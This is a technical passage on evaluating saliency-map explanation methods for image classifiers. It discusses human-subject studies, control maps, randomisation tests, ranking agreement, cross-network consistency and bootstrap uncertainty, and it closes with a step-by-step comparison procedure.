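| Nothing | 85.44 | 73.63 | 59.59 |
| Grad-CAM | 87.50 | 75.24 | 58.74 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 91.83 | 70.97 | 57.62 |
| PoolNet (control map) | 89.33 | 72.05 | 55.51 |
| Three nearest images | 92.70 | 71.11 | 64.98 |

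Extremal Perturbation scored 6.4 points higher than confidence alone on easy images and 2.0 points lower on hard ones. Showing the nearest images gave the highest scores on both. On hard images, all three heatmaps did worse than showing no explanation.

Each percentage comes from only about 200 judgements. The published figures for hard images correspond to 115 correct answers out of 193 with confidence alone and 141 out of 217 with the nearest images. If the answers are independent, the standard error of the difference is

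$$\sqrt{\frac{0.596\times 0.404}{193}+\frac{0.650\times 0.350}{217}}=0.048$$

The nearest images beat confidence alone by 0.054, or about 1.1 standard errors, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because each participant judged six or seven of the hard images and some people are better at the task than others.

By the same calculation, Extremal Perturbation's lead on easy images is about 2.1 standard errors, and its deficit on hard images is only 0.4. The total change from easy to hard images is 8.4 points, or about 1.4 standard errors. The table therefore suggests, but doesn't establish, that the method's value depends on how hard the images are.

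Most of the benefit of showing people the nearest images came from hard images that the classifier had labelled correctly. Participants who saw the nearest images accepted 83.93% of these labels, compared with 75.51% for those who saw only the classifier's confidence. When the classifier was confident but wrong, the two groups rejected 44.76% and 43.16% of the labels, both worse than guessing. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that similar pictures give people a reason to accept a correct label despite low confidence, whereas a heatmap often highlights the main object whether the label is right or wrong.

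The medium level has a problem with wrong labels. The researchers examined images that participants had misjudged when they were shown the nearest images, and about 63% had debatable ImageNet labels. In some of these cases the participant may have been right.

Across all ImageNet images, including the adversarial ones, participants averaged 76.08% accuracy with the nearest images, 73.85% with Extremal Perturbation, 72.58% with Grad-CAM, 72.44% with confidence alone and 72.06% with the control map. Accuracy was significantly higher with the nearest images than with Grad-CAM or the control map. The three heatmaps did not differ significantly, so there is no clear sign that a map of what the classifier used helped more than a map of the most conspicuous object.

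### Dog breeds and expert users

Few participants knew enough about dog breeds to overrule the classifier. On the hard level of Stanford Dogs, they scored 45.30% when they saw only the classifier's confidence, and between 39.58% and 43.66% when they saw an explanation. They rejected 25.86% of the classifier's confident mistakes with confidence alone, and 15.24% with Extremal Perturbation.

Explanations can also make people more willing to agree with the classifier. Participants accepted 66.67% of the labels on natural dog pictures when shown only the classifier's confidence, and over 73% with either the nearest images or Extremal Perturbation, although only half of the labels were correct. The control map lowered acceptance to 62.66%. It helped participants reject wrong labels, but Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the poor quality of the maps, which made people distrust the predictions.

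The researchers repeated the ImageNet test with 11 experts, all doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers in machine learning and computer vision. The six who saw the nearest images averaged 76.67%, and the five who saw Grad-CAM averaged 68.00%. The nearest images still had an advantage among experts, but with so few people this is weak evidence. No expert group saw the confidence alone, so the comparison can't show whether Grad-CAM helped experts.

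### Reweighting to natural frequencies

The test contained equal numbers of easy, medium and hard images, but hard images are rare in practice. Of the 38,523 ImageNet pictures that fit one of the three levels, 75.19% are easy, 17.26% medium and 7.55% hard. To estimate accuracy on the natural mixture, Nguyen and colleagues weighted each of the six cells by its frequency:

$$\text{Acc}=\sum_{b=1}^{6} R_b\,\text{Acc}_b$$

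Here $\text{Acc}_b$ is the accuracy in cell $b$ and $R_b$ is the share of natural images that belong to it.

Reweighting from the equal mixture to the natural one widened Grad-CAM's lead over confidence alone from 0.7 points (73.88% vs. 73.17%) to 4.0 (88.77% vs. 84.79%). Most natural images have correct labels with high confidence, and on these Grad-CAM users were right 98.02% of the time, compared with 92.23% for confidence alone. The reweighted score therefore depends mainly on how often people accept correct, confident labels. A method's users could be wrong on every hard image and its score would drop by only 7.55 points.

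The paper compares these estimates with the threshold baseline, which scored 80.79%, and concludes that people and the classifier together do better than the classifier alone. However, the baseline's score is for the whole validation set, while the estimates for people leave out images with a confidence of 0.3 to 0.4 or 0.6 to 0.8. The paper describes the number of omitted images as not major, but they make up a fifth of the 48,203 that remained after greyscale and very small pictures were removed.

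The paper's own figures allow a fairer comparison. The baseline scores 100% on easy images and 0% on hard ones, so only its accuracy on medium images is missing. Raising the threshold from 0.40 to 0.55 adds 1.35 points to its accuracy on the whole set, and raising it further to 0.60 loses 0.20. Its right decisions on medium images therefore outnumber its wrong ones by 1.55% of the whole set. Medium images make up about 13.8% of the set, which implies an accuracy of 55.6% on them. On the same mixture as the participants, the baseline would score

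$$0.7519\times 1+0.1726\times 0.556+0.0755\times 0=0.848$$

This is the same as the 84.79% scored by people who saw only the confidence. Their apparent gain of four points over the baseline comes from the difference in images, although the further gain with Grad-CAM remains. On Stanford Dogs, the same calculation gives a baseline of about 85%. People shown the nearest images scored 82.88%, which is above the published baseline of 81.14% but below the baseline on comparable images.

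In the follow-up paper *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022) abandoned the three levels. For each classifier, they randomly drew 300 correctly and 300 wrongly classified images, and for ImageNet they used a cleaner set of labels. They also studied an arrangement in which the classifier decides the cases where it is confident and people judge the rest. In that arrangement, people would never see the confident mistakes that made up half of the 2021 hard level.

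### Localisation scores and human accuracy

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether automatic scores predict how accurate people are when shown a map. For the 150 correctly classified natural images from each dataset, they scored the Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbation maps with the pointing game, intersection over union (IoU) and weakly supervised localisation. They correlated these scores with the accuracy of the people who had seen the same maps.

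The highest correlation with human accuracy was 0.22, for IoU with Grad-CAM on ImageNet, which means that IoU accounts for about 5% of the variation in human accuracy. For the same maps, the pointing game reached 0.21 and localisation 0.15. In the other three combinations of method and dataset, every correlation was between -0.12 and 0.07.

Part of the weakness may come from noise. Only about two people judged each image with each kind of map, so the measured accuracy for an image was usually 0%, 50% or 100%. Random error in either quantity lowers the correlation between them. If only 30% of the variation in measured accuracy were real (an invented share), an observed correlation of 0.22 would correspond to an underlying one of

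$$\frac{0.22}{\sqrt{0.30}}=0.40$$

The restriction to correct labels also limits these correlations, because a participant is then right whenever they accept the label. The correlations can measure whether people accept correct labels more often when the map falls on the object, but not whether a map helps them catch mistakes.

### Learning to predict the classifier

A person can judge a label correctly by looking at the picture, without learning anything about the classifier. Colin, Fel and colleagues avoided this problem in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2022) by testing whether people learn to predict the classifier's output. They collected data from 1,150 people in three experiments, and about 240 people in each experiment passed the checks for cooperation.

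A participant studied five images with the classifier's predictions and, in most groups, a saliency map for each image. The participant then predicted the classifier's output on seven new images without maps. This cycle took place three times. Hiding the maps during the test ensures that they can't simply give away the answer. After $K$ training images, the usefulness of a method is

$$\text{Utility-}K=\frac{\text{accuracy after training with maps}}{\text{accuracy after training without maps}}$$

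The overall utility combines the three sessions, and a value above 1 means the maps helped. A control group saw maps that were computed without the classifier and showed visually conspicuous regions.

| Maps | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | ImageNet foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
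| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

In the first experiment, the classifier separated huskies from wolves by the background. Participants predicted its outputs significantly better with Grad-CAM, occlusion or SmoothGrad than with no map. By the last session, participants trained with Grad-CAM predicted 84.1% of the outputs correctly, against 62.9% for those without maps. In the second experiment, the classifier separated two plant families by features such as leaf veins. Gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients were significantly better than no map in that experiment.

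No method helped on ImageNet, but the choice of images matters for this result. Colin and colleagues used only two classes, kit fox and red fox, because the classifier confused them often enough for half of the predictions shown to be wrong. A participant who recognised every fox correctly would therefore match the classifier only half the time, no better than guessing. This is a sensible way to neutralise prior knowledge, but the experiment tests only one easily confused pair of classes, not ImageNet as a whole.

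Wrong predictions alone can't explain the failure, because half of the husky and wolf predictions were also wrong and the maps helped there. Colin and colleagues suggest that a saliency map shows which regions the classifier used but not which features in them mattered. If it highlights the ears of both foxes, a person still has to guess what about the ears led to the prediction. Maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike, which supports this explanation. The evidence comes from only three datasets, which also differ in other ways.

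The researchers found little relation between utility and faithfulness as measured by deletion. In the two experiments where maps helped, some of the least useful methods scored among the best on deletion. Six methods per dataset are too few to establish a negative relation, but the results show that a good deletion score doesn't guarantee a useful map.

### User performance and automatic scores

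Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, compared Grad-CAM, Guided Backprop and LIME on user ratings, user performance and seven automatic scores. The analysis covered 166 graduates in information or communication technology, each of whom saw maps from one method. The classifier was a ResNet-50, and the researchers chose 12 ImageNet classes at random rather than by difficulty.

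For each class, participants saw three images with their maps, estimated the percentage of the class that the classifier gets right, and predicted which of six further images it would classify correctly. The three kinds of evaluation favoured different methods:

| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backprop | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in estimated accuracy, in points | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions for single images | 37% | 39% | 40% |
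| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |
| Salience inside the annotated box | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

Trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly. Grad-CAM users estimated accuracy significantly better than the other two groups, and predicted single images significantly better than LIME users. Guided Backprop scored best on four of the seven automatic scores, including deletion and the share of salience inside the box.

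Whether an error rate of 37% is better than guessing depends on how many of the images the classifier got right. A standard ResNet-50 classifies about 76% of ImageNet validation images correctly. If the images in the experiment were typical, a participant who always answered "correct" would have been wrong only about 24% of the time. Grad-CAM was the most helpful of the three methods, but the experiment doesn't show that it was better than having no map, because every group saw maps.

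Kares and colleagues then tested whether people estimated a class's accuracy better when its maps had better automatic scores. The relation was significant for 12 of the 21 combinations of method and score, but in seven of those 12, better scores went with worse estimates. Estimates were better with better deletion scores for Guided Backprop and LIME, and with more salience inside the box for Grad-CAM and Guided Backprop.

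These results don't contradict the weak link to deletion that Colin and colleagues found, because that study compared whole methods, while these results compare classes within one method. The results are also less certain than the significance tests suggest. The analysis allowed for differences between participants, but each automatic score had only 12 values per method, one for each class. Two or three classes that happened to have both good scores and an easily guessed accuracy could produce such a relation by themselves.

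### Choosing images by how their explanations look

Researchers sometimes choose test images after looking at the explanations. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to pick the most accurate of three classifiers in *Conversational Explanations*, a study of chatbots that answer questions about saliency maps. The classifiers were a Swin Transformer (84.1% accuracy), VGG-16 (71.6%) and AlexNet (56.5%). Participants saw five images on which all three classifiers made the same predictions, so only the explanations differed.

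The researchers chose images for which the more accurate models had "more reasonable" explanations, meaning those that highlighted distinctive features of the class and avoided irrelevant ones. On these images, people can identify the most accurate classifier by picking the one with the best-looking map, but this may not work on other images. As a made-up example, suppose the more accurate of two classifiers has the better-looking map on 55% of all images. Someone who always picks the classifier with the better-looking map would be right 55% of the time on random images and 100% on the chosen ones.

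Before any conversation, participants picked the right classifier about 79% of the time with Grad-CAM, 47% with SHAP, 36% with LIME and 21% with Integrated Gradients. Guessing would give 33%. These figures measure how easily people recognised the intended difference between the maps, not how often Grad-CAM would lead someone to the better classifier on ordinary images.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that explanations don't always contain information useful for choosing a model, and say they were testing people's understanding, not the explanations. The selection of images is defensible for that purpose. Both groups saw the same kind of selected images, and participants who talked to the new chatbot improved more than those who reread the material. The improvement may not carry over to images on which a less accurate classifier has the more convincing map.

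Choosing pictures that people recognise easily also restricts a study. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) describes a survey that used ten well-known animals, such as elephants, pandas and zebras, after a pilot study showed that respondents could recognise them and judge their features. For each photograph, the 148 respondents chose up to two favourites from as many as six explanations. ProtoPNet, a network that compares parts of an image with learned examples, received 1,045 points, compared with 763 for a method based on visual concepts and 643 for RISE.

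Respondents' choices were related to the features they considered important, such as an elephant's trunk or a tiger's stripes. The survey therefore measured plausibility on images where people already knew the answer. It offers no evidence about which explanation would help them with an animal that they or the classifier found hard to recognise.

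## Comparing methods and reporting the result

A comparison of explanation methods should begin with control maps, which ignore the classifier, scored on the same images and in the same way as the real maps. Without those control scores, a reader can tell little from a deletion score of 0.15.

### What the control maps catch

Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, used 14 automatic scores to rank nine explanation methods together with three controls. The first control, a map of random values, shows what a method can score with no information. The second, an edge detector, shows how well a method can score by marking conspicuous outlines. The third, a bright blob in the middle of the picture, shows how well a method can score because photographers tend to centre the subject. The study used 2,000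 ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50 and VGG-16, and 2,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with another ResNet-50.

A faithfulness score should rank all three controls last, but none did so on every network and dataset. With ResNet-50, deletion and a variant that removes whole patches ranked the random map well, perhaps because scattered black pixels disrupt a classifier's predictions wherever they are. Another score, which checks whether confidence keeps rising as more salient pixels are restored, ranked the central blob first or last depending on the dataset.

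On other kinds of score, a control's good result can be accurate. The blob, for example, is perfectly stable under small changes to the image because it never changes with the image. Stability alone is therefore no reason to choose a method.

In *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025) report that a random map beat every real method on a score called Random Logit. They tested five methods on three collections of satellite images, using 1,024 test images from each. Random Logit compares the map for the target class with the map for another class, and is higher when the two differ. The random map scored 0.96, 0.97 and 0.98 on the three collections, while the best real method scored 0.81, 0.83 and 0.73. Random maps generated independently for each class differ from one another, so they appear perfectly class-specific. Using the same random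 map for every class of an image would remove this advantage.

The random map also came first for average stability under noise on two of the three collections, but every real method beat it on both faithfulness scores on every collection. The random map was most informative as a control on a localisation score, the share of the most salient pixels that fall in the annotated area. On one collection it scored 0.47 and the five methods scored between 0.48 and 0.50, which could look like moderate success without that comparison.

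### Randomising the classifier's weights

Adebayo and colleagues devised a test that alters the classifier instead of the map. It replaces the network's weights with random values layer by layer, starting from the output, and recomputes the saliency map each time. If the map hardly changes, it can't depend much on what the network learned. An edge detector fails this test because it uses only the image and not the network's weights.

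A random map passes the randomisation test because it comes out differently every time. Stassin and colleagues point out that any explanation method with a large random component can pass for the same reason. Klotz and colleagues used a later version of the test, which randomises the whole network and measures how much more disorderly the map becomes. The random map still matched or beat at least one real method on each image collection. The test can expose a method that ignores the classifier, but it is a poor way to rank the methods that pass.

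Failing the test can also be ambiguous. When only the last layer is random, the earlier layers still detect hulls and masts, so a faithful map of the altered network may still highlight the boat. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* also mentions the criticism that general checks unconnected to any task may bias the choice of methods.

The benchmark can also use the randomised copy of the classifier as a control for the main score, by computing each method's maps on the copy and scoring them on the trained classifier. If Grad-CAM's maps from the trained classifier have a deletion score of 0.12 and its maps from the randomised copy have 0.13 (invented numbers), most of the result comes from properties, such as smoothness, that don't depend on what the classifier learned.

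### Do the images agree on the ranking?

A method can beat every control on average and still lose on many single images. To measure how consistent the ranking is, Tomsett and colleagues borrowed an idea from psychological testing, where several raters assess the same thing. Here each image is a rater that ranks the explanation methods. Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement between the raters with the disagreement expected by chance:

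$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

For complete rankings without ties, $D_o$ is the average squared difference between the ranks that two images give to the same method. $D_e$ is the same average over all pairs of ranks in the table, whichever method they belong to. Take four images and three methods (invented ranks):

| | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Image 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
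| Image 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Image 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Each method has six pairs of ranks. The squared differences add up to 3 for A, 8 for B and 3 for C, so $D_o = 14/18 = 0.778$. The whole table has 66 pairs, whose squared differences add up to 96, so $D_e = 96/66 = 1.455$. Alpha is therefore

$$\alpha = 1-\frac{0.778}{1.455}=0.465$$

This calculation should exclude control maps. If a control ranked fourth on all four images, alpha would rise to 0.78, even though the rankings of A, B and C would be no more consistent across images.

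Low agreement, such as Tomsett and colleagues found, can come from random variation or from a ranking of methods that changes with image difficulty. Suppose method A beats method B on every easy image and loses on every hard one, with equal numbers of each. Alpha is then about 0 for the whole set but exactly 1 within each difficulty level. Computing alpha separately for each level would distinguish this case from random variation.

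*Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* offers some evidence that the best method is less consistent from image to image when the classes are harder to tell apart. It used photograph grids similar to those described earlier. With ResNet-50, alpha was 0.88 for grids of tabby cats and sports cars, and 0.71 for grids from all of ImageNet. With VGG-11, a smaller network, alpha stayed below 0.6.

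A low alpha doesn't make the average ranking worthless. The formula given earlier for averaging several training runs also applies, roughly, to averaging ranks over images. With an alpha of only 0.07 and 196 images, the expected correlation between the average ranks from two such sets of images is

$$\frac{196\times 0.07}{1+195\times 0.07}=0.94$$

The average can therefore be quite repeatable even though it gives almost no information about which method is best on a particular image. That may be enough for someone choosing a single method for a whole product, but it is less useful to a doctor looking at one scan.

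### Training the classifier to suit the benchmark

Gomez and Mouchère (2023), in *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification*, tried to raise alpha by changing how the classifier is trained. They compared twelve explanation methods on a ResNet-50, using 100 to 200 test images from each of five datasets (birds, cars, aircraft, endoscopy images and human embryos).

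They changed the training in three ways, alone and in combination. The first was to add images with masked or blurred regions, like those that the faithfulness scores produce. The second was to add adversarial images. The third was to use the focal loss, which gives less weight to images that the network already classifies confidently and so tends to improve calibration:

$$L=-(1-p)^{\gamma}\ln p$$

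Here $p$ is the probability of the true class, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the loss discounts easy images. With the masked images and the focal loss together, alpha on the car photographs changed as follows:

| Faithfulness score | Standard training | Changed training |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in confidence when salient regions are hidden | 0.071 | 0.360 |
| Drop in confidence when everything else is hidden (Average Drop) | 0.606 | 0.496 |
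| Correlation between salience and the gain from unblurring single patches | 0.527 | 0.419 |

Averaged over all datasets and scores, this combination raised alpha by 0.067. All three changes together raised it by 0.083, while adversarial images alone lowered it by 0.013.

A higher alpha did not always mean that fewer images were needed to find the best method. Gomez and Mouchère estimated the share of test images needed to keep the same winner with 95% probability. With masked images and the focal loss, this share rose from 70.0% to 75.6% for the four perturbation methods, even though their alpha rose by 0.111. For the four methods in the Grad-CAM family, it fell from 47.3% to 28.5%, although their alpha rose by only 0.016. Alpha reflects the whole ranking, whereas the number of images needed to find the winner depends mainly on how often each method comes first.

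The more serious objection is that the new ranking applies to a different classifier. Retraining raised accuracy on altered bird photographs from 44.1% to 58.1% and lowered it on normal ones from 76.6% to 73.9%. As with ROAR, a method that explains the retrained network well may not be the best for the original. The training masks also came from an average of the last feature maps, so their shapes resembled Grad-CAM's regions, which could favour that family of methods. None of this matters to a developer who intends to deploy the retrained network, but someone who has to explain an existing classifier can't use the result directly.

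### Other networks and other settings

Even a ranking that is stable on one network may not hold on another. In *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2024) ranked eight methods on 13 combinations of network and dataset by removing either the most or the least salient pixels first. The rankings differed widely between combinations. They were highly consistent between checkpoints of a single training run, but those checkpoints share most of their training, so this is weaker evidence than agreement between independently trained networks would be. ROAD, which had made rankings more consistent in its original tests, did no better than simple replacement values on this wider range of networks and datasets.

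They remedy this by combining the rankings into one. For each pair of methods, they take the share $P$ of settings in which the first beats the second and convert it to log odds, $\ln\big(P/(1-P)\big)$. A method that beats another in 20 of 26 settings has log odds of 1.20 against it. The combined ranking suits someone who must choose a method before knowing the classifier. If the classifier is already known, including other settings may only dilute the results from the relevant one.

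The networks in that study were all convolutional. The benchmark *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, August 2026) included transformers. It tested 13 methods on eight networks with the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs, though two attention-based methods worked on only one network. The table gives some results for Grad-CAM and VarGrad. The last two columns show the share of a map's salience that falls inside the object's exact outline.

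| Network | Grad-CAM, pointing game | Grad-CAM, salience in outline | VarGrad, salience in outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 (standard transformer) | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Swin-B | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
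| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| Random control | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

Grad-CAM got three perfect scores in the pointing game, but the target was easy to hit. It was a box around the object, and a random point landed in it 61% of the time. Only about half of the salience in the maps with perfect scores fell on the object itself.

On EfficientViT-B2, Grad-CAM did worse than a random point. The two EfficientViT networks use linear attention, which needs less computation than standard attention and lets every position draw on the whole image. Nishankar and colleagues found that the final feature map was much flatter than Swin's, so Grad-CAM's peak did not reliably land on the object. The networks also differ in size, from 9 to 88 million parameters, so the type of attention may not be the only cause.

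The rank correlation in the pointing game averaged 0.35 across all pairs of networks, with a 95% interval from 0.21 to 0.48, and was 0.17 between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2. The rankings probably agree more than these figures suggest. On ResNet-50, eight of the eleven methods scored between 0.92 and 0.98, so small chance differences determined much of their order. Grad-CAM's sharp drop is better evidence that results on one network don't hold on another, because it appears in both scores.

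### How much is chance?

One of the faithfulness scores in the same benchmark gave averages between -0.072 and 0.085, and a statistical test found no order of methods common to the eight networks (p = 0.57). Nishankar and colleagues call this score noise, partly because single images vary by about 0.23 around the average. But an average over 1,000 images is much more precise than a single image. Its standard error is

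$$\frac{0.23}{\sqrt{1000}}=0.007$$

By this standard, many of the differences between methods on a single network would be real, even if the methods' ranking changed from one network to the next.

Another possible explanation is that the results for PVT-v2, MobileViT-v2 and EfficientViT-B1 come from only about 50 images. All 33 pointing-game scores for these models are even hundredths, such as 0.84 or 0.92. This would always happen with 50 images, because each is worth 0.02, but with 1,000 images about half of the scores should be odd hundredths. If so, the standard error of these models' faithfulness averages is 0.033, and the differences among those averages are about what chance would produce.

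Bootstrapping over images measures this uncertainty directly:

1. From the $n$ test images, draw $n$ at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Keep every method's score for a drawn image together, and recompute each method's average.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and record the difference between two methods each time. The middle 95% of these differences is a confidence interval for the true difference.

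Keeping the scores together can make the comparison much more precise. Suppose that two methods score as follows on five images (invented numbers):

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Method B | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| Difference | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

The average difference is 0.05, with a standard error of 0.0045 because the two rows come from the same images. If they came from different images, the standard error would be 0.20, and a difference of 0.05 could easily be due to chance.

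The bootstrap also shows when a single image dominates an average. In a stability test of Grad-CAM++ on EfficientViT-B1 with 100 images, Nishankar and colleagues report a median of 0.71 and a mean of 276, because one image scored about 23,000. More than a third of bootstrap samples would leave that image out, so the interval for the mean would be very wide.

A significance test should not treat the number of bootstrap samples as if it were the number of images. Gomez and Mouchère drew 5,000 bootstrap samples for each kind of training and then ran a significance test on the two sets of 5,000 alphas. If two alphas differ by 0.01 and each has a bootstrap standard deviation of 0.04, the difference is well within the uncertainty. Such a test would still put it at 12.5 standard errors, and drawing more samples would raise that figure. It is safer to check whether the confidence interval for the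 difference includes zero.

Resampling images captures only some of the uncertainty. A conclusion about a type of network also requires testing several trained networks of that type, and a method that uses random masks, such as RISE, requires several runs. If a dataset contains many scans per patient, the bootstrap should resample patients, since scans of the same person tend to be alike.

### A procedure for the comparison

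1. Fix the difficulty measure and its cut-offs before looking at any explanation scores. Otherwise a researcher can try several splits and keep the one that favours a preferred method. If two methods are equally good, ten independent splits have a 40% chance of producing at least one difference that is significant at the 5% level. In a published table, warning signs are an odd cut-off, such as the hardest 17%, and cut-offs that change between datasets for no stated reason.

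2. Take the difficulty measure from models other than the tested one, preferably with different designs. This avoids the self-reference problem, which shows when the tested network is far less accurate on the hard subset than networks that match it on the full set, or when each classifier in the table has a different number of hard images. A study of the classifier's own uncertainty is the exception, and its table should name the classifier's confidence as the measure.

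3. Report every difficulty level, and also the average weighted by how common each level is in practice. This prevents a single number from hiding a reversal like that of P and Q. A table with only one column, whether for all images or for hard ones, can't rule out such a reversal. Each level also needs its number of images, the classifier's accuracy and the scores of the control maps.

4. Compare all methods on the same images and for the same target classes. Otherwise a method that fails on awkward images may be averaged over the easier ones that remain. When Nishankar and colleagues tested Grad-CAM++ on MaxViT-S, it produced no usable map for 78 of 100 images. Signs of this error are image counts that differ between methods and scores copied from earlier papers. The table should give the number of failures, and the averages should cover the images on which every method produced a map.

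5. Bootstrap over images within each level, and give an interval for the difference between methods. This guards against reading a ranking into chance. The typical sign is a best score in bold type that leads by 0.01, with no interval. A standard deviation across images is no substitute, because it describes how much the images vary and hardly shrinks as their number grows.

6. Publish the list of images with each one's difficulty, target class and score for every method. Other researchers can then test a different mixture of easy and hard images, remove wrong labels or find the one image that dominates an average. Without the list, an error in the selection can go unnoticed. A caption that mentions only "1,000 random images" gives readers no way to check, although scores that are all multiples of 0.02 may still give away a smaller number.
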